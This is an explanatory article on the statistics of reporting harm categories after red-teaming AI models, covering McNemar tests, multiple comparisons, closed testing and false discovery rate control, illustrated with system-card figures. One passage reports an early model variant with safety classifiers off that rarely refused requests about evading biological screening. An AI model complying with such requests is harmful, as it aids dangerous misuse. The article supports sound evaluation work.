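# Choosing which harm categories to report after red teaming: closed testing and its limits

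## How red-team results become a list of reported harms

Red teaming means attacking an AI model on purpose to learn what harmful output it will produce. A red-team run is a set of these attempts, each with a score. The attacks may come from hired experts, other AI models that write them automatically, or a file of prompts that worked on earlier models. The harms have little in common (a recipe for a weapon, a sexual story about a child, encouragement for someone planning suicide), so developers sort the attempts into harm categories such as hate, extremism or self-harm and score each category separately. Any subset of attempts with its own score is called a slice. A harm category is a slice, and "hate prompts written in Turkish" would be a narrower one.

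A judge decides whether each output counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, but at scale it is usually another language model. OpenAI described its judges as "LLM-based grading models" in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card. The attack success rate is calculated from the judge's verdicts, and readers need to check whether the developer is counting attempts or goals. Suppose attackers pursue 40 goals with five attempts at each, and 20 of the 200 attempts work. The attack success rate is 10% of attempts, but if those 20 successes fall on 15 different goals, it is 37.5% of goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter count in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

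System cards are documents that developers publish alongside a new model. A card may include a table of every harm category, but its text discusses the few that stood out, and evaluators often choose those after looking at the results. This breaks an assumption behind ordinary statistical tests, that someone chose the question before seeing the answer.

### Eight scores and two stars

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on May 4, compares a new ChatGPT model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on eight categories of disallowed content. The test is a fixed benchmark, not a live red-team run. OpenAI built the prompts from difficult real conversations, around cases that its existing models handled badly. The card also includes a jailbreak test derived from internal red teaming, but OpenAI doesn't break down those results by harm. The benchmark is a useful example here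 because its attempts are sorted by type of harm and each has a verdict. The score is the share of outputs that did not break OpenAI's policy, so the attack success rate is one minus the score.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change | Starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.009 | |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.927 | 0.957 | +0.030 | |
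| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −0.057 | |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −0.077 | |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.006 | |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −0.164 | yes |
| Sexual | 0.857 | 0.806 | −0.051 | yes |
| Sexual/minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −0.035 | |

The stars mark statistically significant changes. OpenAI named gore and sexual content as the exceptions and described the new model as "comparable" to the old one on the other six categories. It defined "comparable" as not significantly different. The attack success rate for gore more than doubled, from 13.3% to 29.7%. Hate fell by 7.7 points and extremism by 5.7, both further than sexual content, but neither has a star.

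A star records the outcome of a hypothesis test, which depends on more than the size of the fall, so this is not a mistake. The null hypothesis, the statement being tested, is that the two models are equally safe on the category. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. When the p-value is below a threshold, by convention 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and awards the star. OpenAI does not state its threshold in this card, so the arithmetic below assumes 5%.

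OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test. "Paired" means that both models answered the same prompts, so each prompt yields two verdicts that belong together. Here are 100 invented prompts:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 75 | 12 |
| **Old model unsafe** | 3 | 10 |

The old model scores 0.87 and the new one 0.78. On 85 prompts the two behave alike, and McNemar's test throws those away, since they give no hint as to which model is safer. That leaves 15 prompts where the verdict flipped, 12 for the worse and 3 for the better. If the models were equally safe, each flip would be a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 comes straight from the binomial distribution (this is what "exact" refers to):

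p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035

C(15,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 15, and the factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. The result is under 5%, so the category gets a star.

Now suppose that 18 prompts flipped for the worse and 9 for the better. The old model still scores 0.87 and the new one still scores 0.78, but the p-value is 0.12 and the star is gone. The same pair of published scores is compatible with either verdict. To recompute a star, a reader needs the two counts of flipped prompts, and OpenAI publishes neither those nor the number of prompts in each category. (It does give counts for other tests in the card, such as 350 virology questions and more than 600 prompts for a test of gender bias.)

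Readers can estimate the number of extremism prompts from the published scores. OpenAI tested the same eight categories again in July and August and reported the results in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and an update to it, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Across the three main tables, the extremism scores take only six values, 1.000, 0.981, 0.962, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 53, 52, 51, 50, 49 and 48 out of 53. If the set does hold 53 prompts, the fall in May from 1.000 to 0.943 amounts to three conversations. The old model failed none, so all three changes must be from pass to fail, and p = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. Five such changes would still have missed the threshold, at p = 0.0625, so at least six would be needed.

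The hate scores fit sets of different sizes, from 52 to 57 prompts, perhaps because the judge returned no verdict on a few prompts for some models. If the set had 52 prompts, the May scores are 47 and 43, a net loss of four conversations, which cannot give a p-value below 0.125 whatever the arrangement of flips. The star for sexual content requires at least six flips, and six flips make a fall of 5.1 points only if the set has 115 prompts or more. So the most likely reason that sexual content has a star and hate does not is that OpenAI tested sexual content on at least twice as many prompts. This inference rests on rounded decimals, but it fits every published score. It is a reason to be careful with the word "comparable", because a drop too small to be significant is not evidence that the model is as safe as before.

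### From one test to eight

A test at the 5% level will report a change that isn't there up to one time in twenty. OpenAI ran eight. If none of the eight categories had really moved, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one star would be as high as

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. It is "up to" 34% because exact tests on small counts are stricter than their label. With only five flipped prompts in a category, for example, no star is possible at all. Independence is a simplification too, given that one model and one set of judges sit behind all eight scores, but whatever the dependence, the chance cannot exceed eight times 5%, or 40%.

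The 34% includes false stars on improvements. If a false alarm means only reporting a category as worse when its null hypothesis is true, it accounts for half of each two-sided test's false-positive rate, and the chance of at least one false alarm in eight independent tests is at most 18%. One-sided tests at 5%, which check only whether the new model is worse, would raise that limit back to 34%.

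A family is the full set of null hypotheses over which statisticians count errors, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in that set. The rate is undefined until someone specifies the family. It could be the eight categories in the table, but OpenAI also commented on statistical significance for four categories of image prompts and for three tests with simulated users in long conversations, covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Including those makes 15 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false star in either direction is then at most 54%. OpenAI does not mention an adjustment for the number of tests anywhere in the card.

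Testing eight categories probably matters little for the gore result, since a fall of 16 points is unlikely to be luck. If nothing had changed, the chance of two or more false declines out of eight would be under 2%, so the two stars together are decent evidence that something got worse. Sexual content alone is harder to judge, because its star would look the same whether the p-value was 0.049 or 0.0001. With the eight p-values, a reader could easily apply a correction (the crudest divides the 5% threshold by eight and requires p below 0.00625), but the card gives stars instead.

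A second way to count errors is to look only at the findings the evaluator reported. If R is the number of reported findings and V is the number of those that are false alarms, the family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least one. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, taken as zero when there are no findings. Suppose an evaluator reports 20 slices as worse and is wrong about one. The report fails by the family-wise standard, even though only 5% of its findings are false, a share many people would accept. The two standards differ little when a card has two stars, but they differ a great deal when an automated attacker searches thousands of slices.

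### How other cards handle their categories

OpenAI was more explicit in July, but only in part of the GPT-5.6 card. For the main table, it wrote only that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore, and it named no test. The card also includes a deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations and lets the new model write the last reply. For this analysis, OpenAI stated its full rule, which was a two-sided Fisher exact test (a relative of McNemar's for samples that are not paired) at a significance level of 0.1, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Two changes met this threshold. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses on mental health fell by roughly as much. At a level of 0.1, eight independent tests would have up to a 57% chance of producing at least one false positive. The filter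 is therefore loose, but because OpenAI disclosed it, readers can count the categories and judge how much to discount the results.

The August update repeats the May comparison. OpenAI rescored both old models and warned that scores from different cards are not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change between cards. Both starred declines remain in the August table. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for gore falls from 0.812 to 0.604 and the score for sexual content from 0.888 to 0.836. The score for hate, which had dropped by 7.7 points in May, is 1.000 for both models. These results can't be called a replication, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many prompts the two tables share or what changed in the grading. Still, they suggest that the May figure for hate was weak evidence either way.

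By September the summary was shorter. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations, and that a decline on hate in the image tests was not statistically significant. The card does include 95% confidence intervals for one group of attacks, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. An interval is more useful to an outsider than a star because its width shows roughly how much data the score is based on.

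Anthropic uses different categories. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections for harmful requests in a single message, harmless requests on sensitive topics and longer conversations, and others for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that the model "performs similarly" to earlier ones, and for Claude Opus 5 it wrote "performs comparably". For Claude Mythos 5.1, it called the results mixed and reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That is a frank admission, but the summaries give no threshold for "somewhat" or "similarly", so a reader can't tell how large a decline in one category would have to be before Anthropic mentioned it.

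### Mentioning, redrawing and stopping

Evaluators make choices at several points between the raw verdicts and the published sentence, and the statistical remedy depends on the choice.

The most visible choice is which categories to mention. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, it wrote that the model was generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking and singled out two significant improvements, on nonviolent illicit activity and self-harm. In May, the exceptions it singled out were declines. Choosing which categories to mention doesn't always make the model look better. In the August update, OpenAI introduced six categories for users under 18 and named gains on two of them, age-restricted goods and sexual content. It didn't mention the largest gain in the table, which was on eating disorders, from 0.635 for the previous ChatGPT model to 0.808. It ended the same passage by noting that no differences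 were statistically significant. Whatever the motive, someone who looks over eight categories and tests only the worst-looking one has in effect run eight tests, so the 34% applies to the single reported result.

Redrawing the categories is different because it can change the hypotheses themselves. The May card has two examples. OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore", to distinguish it from requests for help with violent acts, but didn't change the underlying test. The new name has no statistical effect, though it may confuse readers who look for violence in successive cards. OpenAI also merged "harassment" into "hate", saying that they overlapped, and a merger can change whether a result is significant. Suppose hate and harassment each have four flips for the worse and none for the better. Each alone gives p = 0.125, but together they have eight flips for the worse and none for the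 better, which gives p = 0.008. Merging can also hide a significant decline. If hate has six flips for the worse and none for the better (p = 0.03), and harassment has one for the worse and four for the better, the pooled result is seven against four, with p = 0.55. Nothing in the card suggests that the scores influenced OpenAI's merger, but readers can't check that the decision came before the results, and pooling alone allows 255 different subsets of eight categories.

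Developers also change the list of categories by adding and removing tests. OpenAI created test sets for emotional reliance and mental health when it updated GPT-5. For GPT-5.2, it filtered a public jailbreak test to remove the examples that all its models had handled safely. With GPT-6 Astra, it retired two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) because recent models had saturated them. Each change has sensible reasons. For example, running a test that every model passes wastes computing time. But the changes also make the list of categories in any one card depend partly on earlier results.

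The last step is deciding when to stop. A red-team run has no natural end, and attackers who have just found something tend either to declare success or to keep probing the same area. Suppose an evaluator adds attempts in five equal batches, tests after each batch, and stops at the first p-value under 0.05. If nothing is wrong with the model, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of the nominal 5%, even for a single category. Publishing every category in full doesn't correct this, because the stopping rule has already distorted the data.

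When testing stops can also determine which version of a model a finding describes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November and delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the external biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this behavior, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Pre-release testing is meant to lead to such changes, but a report on the updated variant alone would have omitted the earlier failure. SecureBio published both results.

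An evaluator who wants to pick categories after seeing the results, and still have readers believe the picks, can use one of four policies. Closed testing fixes the list of categories beforehand and reports one as worse only if the data also reject every combination of null hypotheses that includes it. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under a set limit, whatever the evaluator picks. Controlling the false discovery rate allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings, which lets it detect more real problems. Testing on new runs uses the first round of attacks only to find categories that may be worse, then bases every claim on new attempts against those categories. Reporting every category removes the choice by publishing each score with its uncertainty.

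## The case for closed testing

Evaluators often have good reasons to choose what to report after seeing the results of a red-team run. They may notice that three middling scores all involve advice to people in distress, or that the category with the worst score hardly matters for the product. They couldn't act on these observations if they had to report whatever has the smallest p-value or choose what to report before the run. Closed testing requires neither. Evaluators fix the list of categories and the tests in advance, and can then look at everything, change their minds as often as they like, and still attach a valid error limit to whatever they report. No developer seems to have published a red-team report that uses closed testing this way, so the examples below come from medicine, genetics and invented data.

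### Letting the user pick

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced closed testing in 1976 to control the family-wise error rate. The method tests combinations of hypotheses to produce a list of individual hypotheses to reject, and researchers usually discarded the results for the combinations once they had the list. In ordinary multiple testing, the user sets an error rate and the procedure returns a set of findings. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2011) let the user choose the findings instead, for any reason, and used the combination results to calculate a limit on how many of those findings could be false alarms.

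One of Goeman and Solari's examples, a list of 16 possible side effects of a drug, each with a p-value, looks a lot like a red-team report. The smallest p-value is 0.02, for anemia, and neither a family-wise correction nor the standard procedure for the false discovery rate rejects any hypothesis. But a researcher might notice that three of the side effects with lower p-values involve the digestive tract: diarrhea (0.04), nausea and vomiting (0.04) and stomatitis, an inflammation of the mouth (0.08). Although nobody had singled out that group in advance, closed testing still shows, at 95% confidence, that at least one of the three is a real side effect. It also shows that at least two of the three side effects with the smallest p-values are real, and at least five of the ten with the smallest. These results depend on the assumption that the 16 p-values are independent, which Goeman and Solari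 admit is open to dispute.

### The rule and its proof

Suppose an evaluator has m harm categories, and the null hypothesis for each is that the new model is no worse than the old one. An intersection hypothesis is the claim that several of these null hypotheses are true at once, for example that the new model is no worse on hate and no worse on privacy. Closed testing has four steps.

1. List every combination of one or more categories. There are 2ᵐ − 1 of them.
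2. Choose a local test for each combination. If every null hypothesis in the combination is true, its local test must have at most a 5% chance of rejecting.
3. Run all the local tests.
4. Reject a combination only if its own local test rejects and the local tests of all the larger combinations that contain it reject too.

To report hate as worse, the evaluator must reject the null hypothesis for hate alone, for hate with privacy, for hate with self-harm, and so on up to the full list of categories.

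Eight categories mean 255 local tests, each with its own 5% chance of error. It may seem strange that the evaluator doesn't have to divide the 5% by 255. The reason is that only one of those tests can cause a false alarm. Let T be the set of all categories whose null hypotheses are true. Nobody knows which categories are in T, but T is one of the combinations on the list, so it has a local test, and that test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting. Now suppose that closed testing makes an error, which means that it rejects some combination I whose null hypotheses are all true. Every category in I is also in T, so T is either I itself or a larger combination containing it. By step 4, closed testing can reject I only if the local test for T rejected as well. So every possible error requires the same unlucky event:

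P(any false rejection) ≤ P(the local test rejects T) ≤ 0.05

If T is empty, every category really is worse and a false alarm is impossible.

The proof works for any local tests, as long as each has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses the same argument for tests that researchers check repeatedly while data come in. The local test for T must then keep the chance of a false rejection to at most 5% across all the checks. Such tests would remain valid if an evaluator kept adding batches until a result was significant, but McNemar's test, recalculated after every batch, would not.

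The same event also gives a limit for any group of categories the evaluator picks. Call the group S, and write |S| for the number of categories in it. The true discovery bound is

d(S) = |S| − (size of the largest subset of S that closed testing does not reject)

and with 95% confidence at least d(S) of the categories in S are really worse. To see why, suppose the local test for T did not reject, which has a probability of at least 95%. The categories in S that are not worse all belong to T, so closed testing cannot have rejected them as a group. The largest unrejected subset of S is therefore at least as big as that group, and what remains after subtracting it can't exceed the number of categories that are really worse. Since all the bounds rest on this single event, they are all correct together. An evaluator can compute every one of them, pick the group with the most interesting bound,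 and lose nothing by having looked.

### Four categories, worked in full

In an invented example, one-sided tests of whether a new model is worse than its predecessor give p-values of 0.005 for hate, 0.030 for self-harm, 0.033 for privacy and 0.40 for extremism. Testing each at the 5% level with no correction for multiple testing flags the first three.

This example uses a local test that the statistician R. J. Simes published in 1986. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2017) studied closed testing with this choice in detail in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*. For a combination of k categories, the test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th smallest with i × 0.05/k, so the thresholds rise from 0.05/k to 0.05. It rejects if any p-value is at or below its threshold. Equivalently, multiplying the i-th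 smallest p-value by k/i and taking the minimum gives a single p-value for the combination, which is compared with 0.05. For self-harm, privacy and extremism together, the three values are 3 × 0.030 = 0.09, 3/2 × 0.033 = 0.0495 and 0.40. The smallest is 0.0495, just below 0.05, so the test rejects.

| Combination | Simes p-value | Local test | Closed testing | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, self-harm, privacy, extremism | 0.020 | rejects | rejects | 2 |
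| Hate, self-harm, privacy | 0.015 | rejects | rejects | 2 |
| Hate, self-harm, extremism | 0.015 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Hate, privacy, extremism | 0.015 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Self-harm, privacy, extremism | 0.0495 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Hate, self-harm | 0.010 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Hate, privacy | 0.010 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Hate, extremism | 0.010 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
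| Self-harm, privacy | 0.033 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Self-harm, extremism | 0.060 | does not reject | does not reject | 0 |
| Privacy, extremism | 0.066 | does not reject | does not reject | 0 |
| Hate | 0.005 | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Self-harm | 0.030 | rejects | does not reject | 0 |
| Privacy | 0.033 | rejects | does not reject | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.400 | does not reject | does not reject | 0 |

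Hate is the only single category that passes, because all eight combinations containing it have a Simes p-value of 0.020 or less. Self-harm fails because of its pairing with extremism. If the model were no worse on either, the evaluator would have had two chances to get a low p-value, and 0.030 isn't low enough for the lower of two p-values. Privacy fails for the same reason.

Closed testing rejects the hypothesis that the model got worse on neither self-harm nor privacy, but it doesn't reject the hypothesis for either category alone. Two p-values near 0.03 would be unlikely if the model had got worse on neither, so at least one of the two is worse, but the data don't show which. Among hate, self-harm and privacy, the lower bound on the number of worse categories is two. The evaluator can therefore report that the model is worse on hate and on self-harm, privacy or both, with at most a 5%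 chance that any part of the statement is false. Statisticians call the rejection of a combination without any of its members "non-consonant". An evaluator who reported only hate would leave out this result, which is a good reason to run more attempts on both self-harm and privacy, although a developer may be frustrated that it doesn't identify the category that needs fixing.

Choosing categories after the run weakens the guarantee. If the evaluator had decided beforehand to test only self-harm and privacy, the family would contain three combinations, with Simes p-values of 0.033, 0.030 and 0.033. Closed testing would reject all three and name both categories. If the evaluator chooses the same pair from a list of four after the run, closed testing guarantees only one true finding in the pair. Goeman and Solari found a loss of the same size in real data. They took ten body measurements from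 22 men and used a standard algorithm to select the ones that predict body mass. The algorithm selected forearm, waist, height and thigh, all with usual p-values below 0.04. Closed testing over all 1,023 combinations confirmed at least one real predictor among the four. It would have confirmed at least two if the researchers had named the four in advance.

### Holm's method, and how to avoid 2ᵐ tests

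The simplest local test is Bonferroni's, which rejects a combination of k categories if the smallest of their p-values is at most 0.05/k. Closed testing with Bonferroni local tests doesn't require listing the combinations, because it gives the same answers as the procedure in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979). For m categories, that procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It rejects each category whose p-value is at most its threshold and stops at the first failure.

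This works because a category's p-value that is below 0.05/m is also below 0.05/k for every smaller k, so one comparison is enough to reject every combination that contains that category. The remaining combinations have at most m − 1 members, so the next p-value only has to be below 0.05/(m − 1). In the example, hate passes (0.005 against 0.0125) and self-harm fails (0.030 against 0.0167), so Holm's method stops there, and hate is the only category that passes.

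Many researchers still use the plain Bonferroni correction, which tests each category at the 0.05/m level. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, told public health researchers that Holm's method is uniformly better. It rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. If the p-value for self-harm had been 0.015, the category would have qualified for reporting under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni.

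Holm's method can't produce a finding like "self-harm or privacy". With Bonferroni local tests, closed testing never rejects a combination unless it also rejects one of the members, so d(S) is the number of named categories in S. For hate, self-harm and privacy, d(S) is one, whereas it was two with Simes tests. Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, worked out the procedure for single categories with Simes local tests. It names every category that Holm's method does and occasionally more. But Holm's method is valid however the categories depend on one another, while the Simes test needs independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. Hommel had also proposed a stricter version of the Simes test that is valid under any dependence. In the example, it would still name hate but would no longer support the claim about self-harm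 and privacy.

For most other local tests, an evaluator has to test every combination of categories. Eight categories give 255 combinations, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. Goeman and Solari put the practical limit at around 20 to 30 hypotheses. Their R package, written with Meijer to implement *Multiple Testing Methods for Exploratory Research*, has a limit of 31. It takes a list of hypotheses and a local test, and returns the bound for any group of hypotheses the user enters.

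The Simes test has a much faster route. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues proved that the evaluator needs only one number from the whole collection of combinations, the size h of the largest one that closed testing does not reject. To find h, it is enough to test the combinations made of the largest p-values. In the example, extremism alone passes unrejected, and so does privacy with extremism, but self-harm, privacy and extremism together do not, so h = 2. The bound for any group S is then the largest value, over u = 1, 2, …, |S|, of

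1 − u + (number of categories in S with h × p ≤ 0.05u)

h × p is 0.060 for self-harm and 0.066 for privacy. With u = 1, neither value is below 0.05, so the result is 0. With u = 2, both are below 0.10, so the result is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, as in the table. The calculation is exact, and a computer can do it for a million hypotheses almost instantly.

Another way around the computing problem is to start from a few groups instead of all of them. Blanchard, Neuvial and Roquain (2017), in *Post hoc inference via joint family-wise error rate control*, use a "reference family", a set of groups that each have a limit on the number of false alarms. All the limits hold at once with 95% confidence. Suppose one reference group has six categories and at most one false alarm, and a reader picks five categories, four of them from that group. At most one of the four is a false alarm, and the fifth might be one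 too, so at least three of the five are real. With several reference groups, the reader repeats the calculation for each and keeps the largest guaranteed number of real categories.

Closed testing is a special case in which the reference groups are the rejected combinations, each with at least one real finding. The simple sum can give a weaker bound than the groups jointly imply. If {hate} and {self-harm, privacy} are the only reference groups in the four-category example, each guarantees just one real finding among the three categories, but together they guarantee two. Blanchard and colleagues proved that finding the best possible bound from arbitrary reference groups is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. When each group contains the one before it, the simple sum is already the best bound. Their approach is attractive mainly because evaluators can calibrate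 the limits to the dependence in their own data.

### Could another method do better?

An evaluator who wants this kind of guarantee gains nothing by looking outside closed testing for a method that gives the same freedom and finds more. Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) proved this in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*. They considered every method that, with probability at least 95%, gives a correct lower limit on the number of real findings in one group or in many at once, including all family-wise methods and reference families. Each of these methods is either a closed testing procedure in another form or is uniformly improved by one, which means that some closed testing procedure always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

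The argument converts any rival method into closed testing. The local test for a combination of categories applies the rival to those categories alone and rejects the combination if the rival reports at least one real finding. This test is valid because, when every null hypothesis in the combination is true, reporting a real finding is an error, and the rival makes errors at most 5% of the time. Closed testing with these local tests gives bounds at least as high as the rival's own. Converting the plain Bonferroni correction this way produces Holm's method.

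The gains can be large. Goeman, Hemerik and Solari tried the conversion on a method that Katsevich and Ramdas published in 2018, using simulations with 1,000 hypotheses. In one setting with 200 real effects, the original method guaranteed an average of 40.6 real findings among the 200 smallest p-values. Using its limits for some groups to tighten its limits for others raised this to 71.8. Closed testing raised it to 76.4, and more powerful local tests raised it to 81.2.

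A second theorem shows that a closed testing procedure is "admissible", meaning that nothing uniformly improves on it, exactly when all its local tests are admissible. This still leaves a wide choice of local tests. Simes and Bonferroni tests both lead to respectable procedures, and which performs better depends on the data. Evaluators who only want to name individual categories should also prefer local tests that avoid non-consonant rejections, because Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2011) showed in *Consonance and the Closure Method in Multiple Testing* that a procedure that makes such rejections can't be admissible for that purpose.

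The two theorems matter to someone who has already decided that every possible selection should come with a 95% guarantee. That person can stop comparing methods and concentrate on the local test. The theorems are not a reason to choose closed testing over control of the false discovery rate, which limits an average and so falls outside the class they cover. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) extends the closure principle to averages, using e-values in place of local tests.

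### Objections from 2011

*Statistical Science* published Goeman and Solari's paper with three responses by Nicolai Meinshausen, Peter Westfall and Ruth Heller, each titled *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011). Goeman and Solari replied in a *Rejoinder* (2011).

Meinshausen admired the method but doubted that it would scale. Without a shortcut, a regression with 12 variables took his computer more than half a minute. He was more worried about statistical power, the ability to detect real effects. In his simulations, which had ten false null hypotheses and the rest true, the bound was very good for up to a few dozen hypotheses but deteriorated quickly once there were hundreds. Goeman and Solari blamed the local test he had used. Fisher's method adds up the evidence from every p-value in a combination, so hundreds of true nulls mask ten strong signals. They reran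 the simulation with Simes local tests, and the bound was only slightly lower than that of the specialised method Meinshausen had used for comparison.

This objection has little force for harm categories. OpenAI's May table has eight categories, and even the 15 comparisons in the whole card are well within the range Meinshausen found satisfactory. The objection matters more when an automated attacker produces thousands of slices. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues later proved that closed testing with Simes local tests keeps some power however long the list gets, provided there is a minimal amount of real signal, but much of that power is for statements about large groups. If the largest unrejected combination has 900 slices, naming any single slice requires a p-value below 0.05/900, or about 0.00006.

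Westfall showed how much the results depend on the local test by reanalysing a well-known leukemia dataset with 7,129 genes. Holm's method found 37 genes that differed between two types of the disease, while closed testing with Fisher's method found none. Goeman and Solari answered that Fisher's method is good at a different task. It couldn't identify individual genes, but it indicated that at least 1,828 of the 4,082 genes with the smallest p-values differed. Simes local tests identified the same 37 genes as Holm's method and showed that at least 111 more in the full list differed, without identifying which. The figure of 1,828 is probably too high, since Fisher's method assumes independence and both sides agreed it overstates the evidence when genes are correlated. The drug example has the same weakness. The finding about the digestive tract came from Fisher's method, and the same 16 p-values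 produce no findings with Simes local tests.

He also objected to the rigid 5% line and wanted each claim to come with an adjusted p-value, the lowest error rate at which closed testing would still support it. This is the largest local p-value among the combination and all the combinations that contain it. In the four-category example, hate has an adjusted p-value of 0.020. The claim that self-harm or privacy is worse has 0.0495, self-harm alone has 0.060 and privacy alone has 0.066. The last three values are close together, although closed testing at 5% supports only the first of those three claims. If the p-value for privacy had been 0.034 instead of 0.033, it would not have supported that claim either. Goeman and Solari agreed that adjusted p-values are useful and suggested plotting the whole bound against the error rate. A red-team report should give the adjusted values, because "at least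 one of these two" doesn't show how close the result was to the 5% line.

His remaining point was about logically linked hypotheses. Suppose a system card compares three models on hate, and the null hypotheses are that A and B are equally safe, that A and C are, and that B and C are. If any two of these are true, so is the third, so it is impossible for exactly one to be false. Closed testing as Goeman and Solari first described it doesn't use these links, and its bounds are valid but lower than they need to be. Their fix is to have the local test automatically reject any combination that could not be the complete set of true null hypotheses.

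Heller raised the problem that matters most for red teaming. The guarantee requires evaluators to choose the local test before they see the data, but the best test depends on the pattern of harm, which they often don't know until they have looked. In the four-category example, switching to Fisher's method lowers the adjusted p-value for the claim about self-harm and privacy from 0.0495 to about 0.016. An evaluator who tried both tests and reported the smaller p-value would lose the 5% guarantee. Heller pointed out that the list of hypotheses may have the same problem, because a researcher who gets an idea from a graph can't say how many other ideas the graph might have suggested. She proposed exploring part of the data freely, perhaps 100 subjects out of 500, to choose the hypotheses and tests, then applying closed testing to the rest.

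Goeman and Solari called using a pilot practical and elegantly simple, but they had two doubts. A small pilot may not contain enough data to show which test is best, and the same argument would justify running another pilot before the first. They also conceded that no formal method can cover exploratory research at its most open-ended. A red team can address the first doubt more easily than a medical researcher can, since more attempts cost far less than more patients. The concession is harder to get around, because closed testing lets evaluators choose freely only from a list they already have.

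### What a report has to publish

If the local tests are Simes or Bonferroni, readers can make their own selections from a report that gives the full list of categories, a p-value for each one, and the local test with its error rate. From the four p-values above and the words "Simes, 5%", they can rebuild all 15 rows of the table. The p-values should be one-sided if the claims are about categories getting worse. Some local tests use the raw verdicts instead, for example by pooling the flipped prompts from several categories into one McNemar test. The report then has to give the two counts of flipped prompts for each category. OpenAI's May table would only need one more column, with the p-values behind the stars.

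The list must include categories with uninteresting results. Suppose the evaluator in the example drops extremism after seeing its p-value of 0.40, because nothing happened there. Every combination of the remaining three categories has a Simes p-value of 0.033 or less, so closed testing lets the evaluator name hate, self-harm and privacy individually. With extremism included, the evaluator could name only one category. A reader who sees only the shorter table can't tell that a row was deleted. Adding a fifth category after the fact also causes trouble. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the list, or at least depositing a dated copy with someone else, before the run starts.

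Publishing everything also protects readers from omissions. Closed testing limits only false alarms, so an evaluator could leave the hate category out of the summary without breaking the guarantee. But if the table includes its p-value of 0.005, any reader can add the category back with the same 95% confidence the evaluator would have had.

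## The case for controlling the share of false findings

The family-wise standard suits a system card with eight categories, where readers may act on any single line, better than it suits a search for unknown failures. A team that runs an automated attacker against a model for a week will follow up the findings anyway. If 19 are real and one is false, the team wastes an afternoon on the false one. Avoiding it would not be worth missing ten of the real findings. People who take this view prefer to limit the false discovery rate.

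The more lenient standard can let an evaluator report more categories even when only four are tested. In the invented example, the p-values were 0.005 for hate, 0.030 for self-harm, 0.033 for privacy and 0.40 for extremism, and closed testing at 5% identified only hate. The usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with i × 0.05/m. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that passes and reports that category along with every category that has a smaller p-value. The thresholds here are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. Privacy is the last to pass, since 0.033 is below 0.0375, so the evaluator can report hate, self-harm and privacy, even though self-harm's p-value is above its own threshold of 0.025.

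The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Evaluators can't easily show that this holds when slices overlap and the attacker uses each result to decide what to try next. Statisticians have therefore turned to another measure of evidence, the e-value.

### Evidence as a bet

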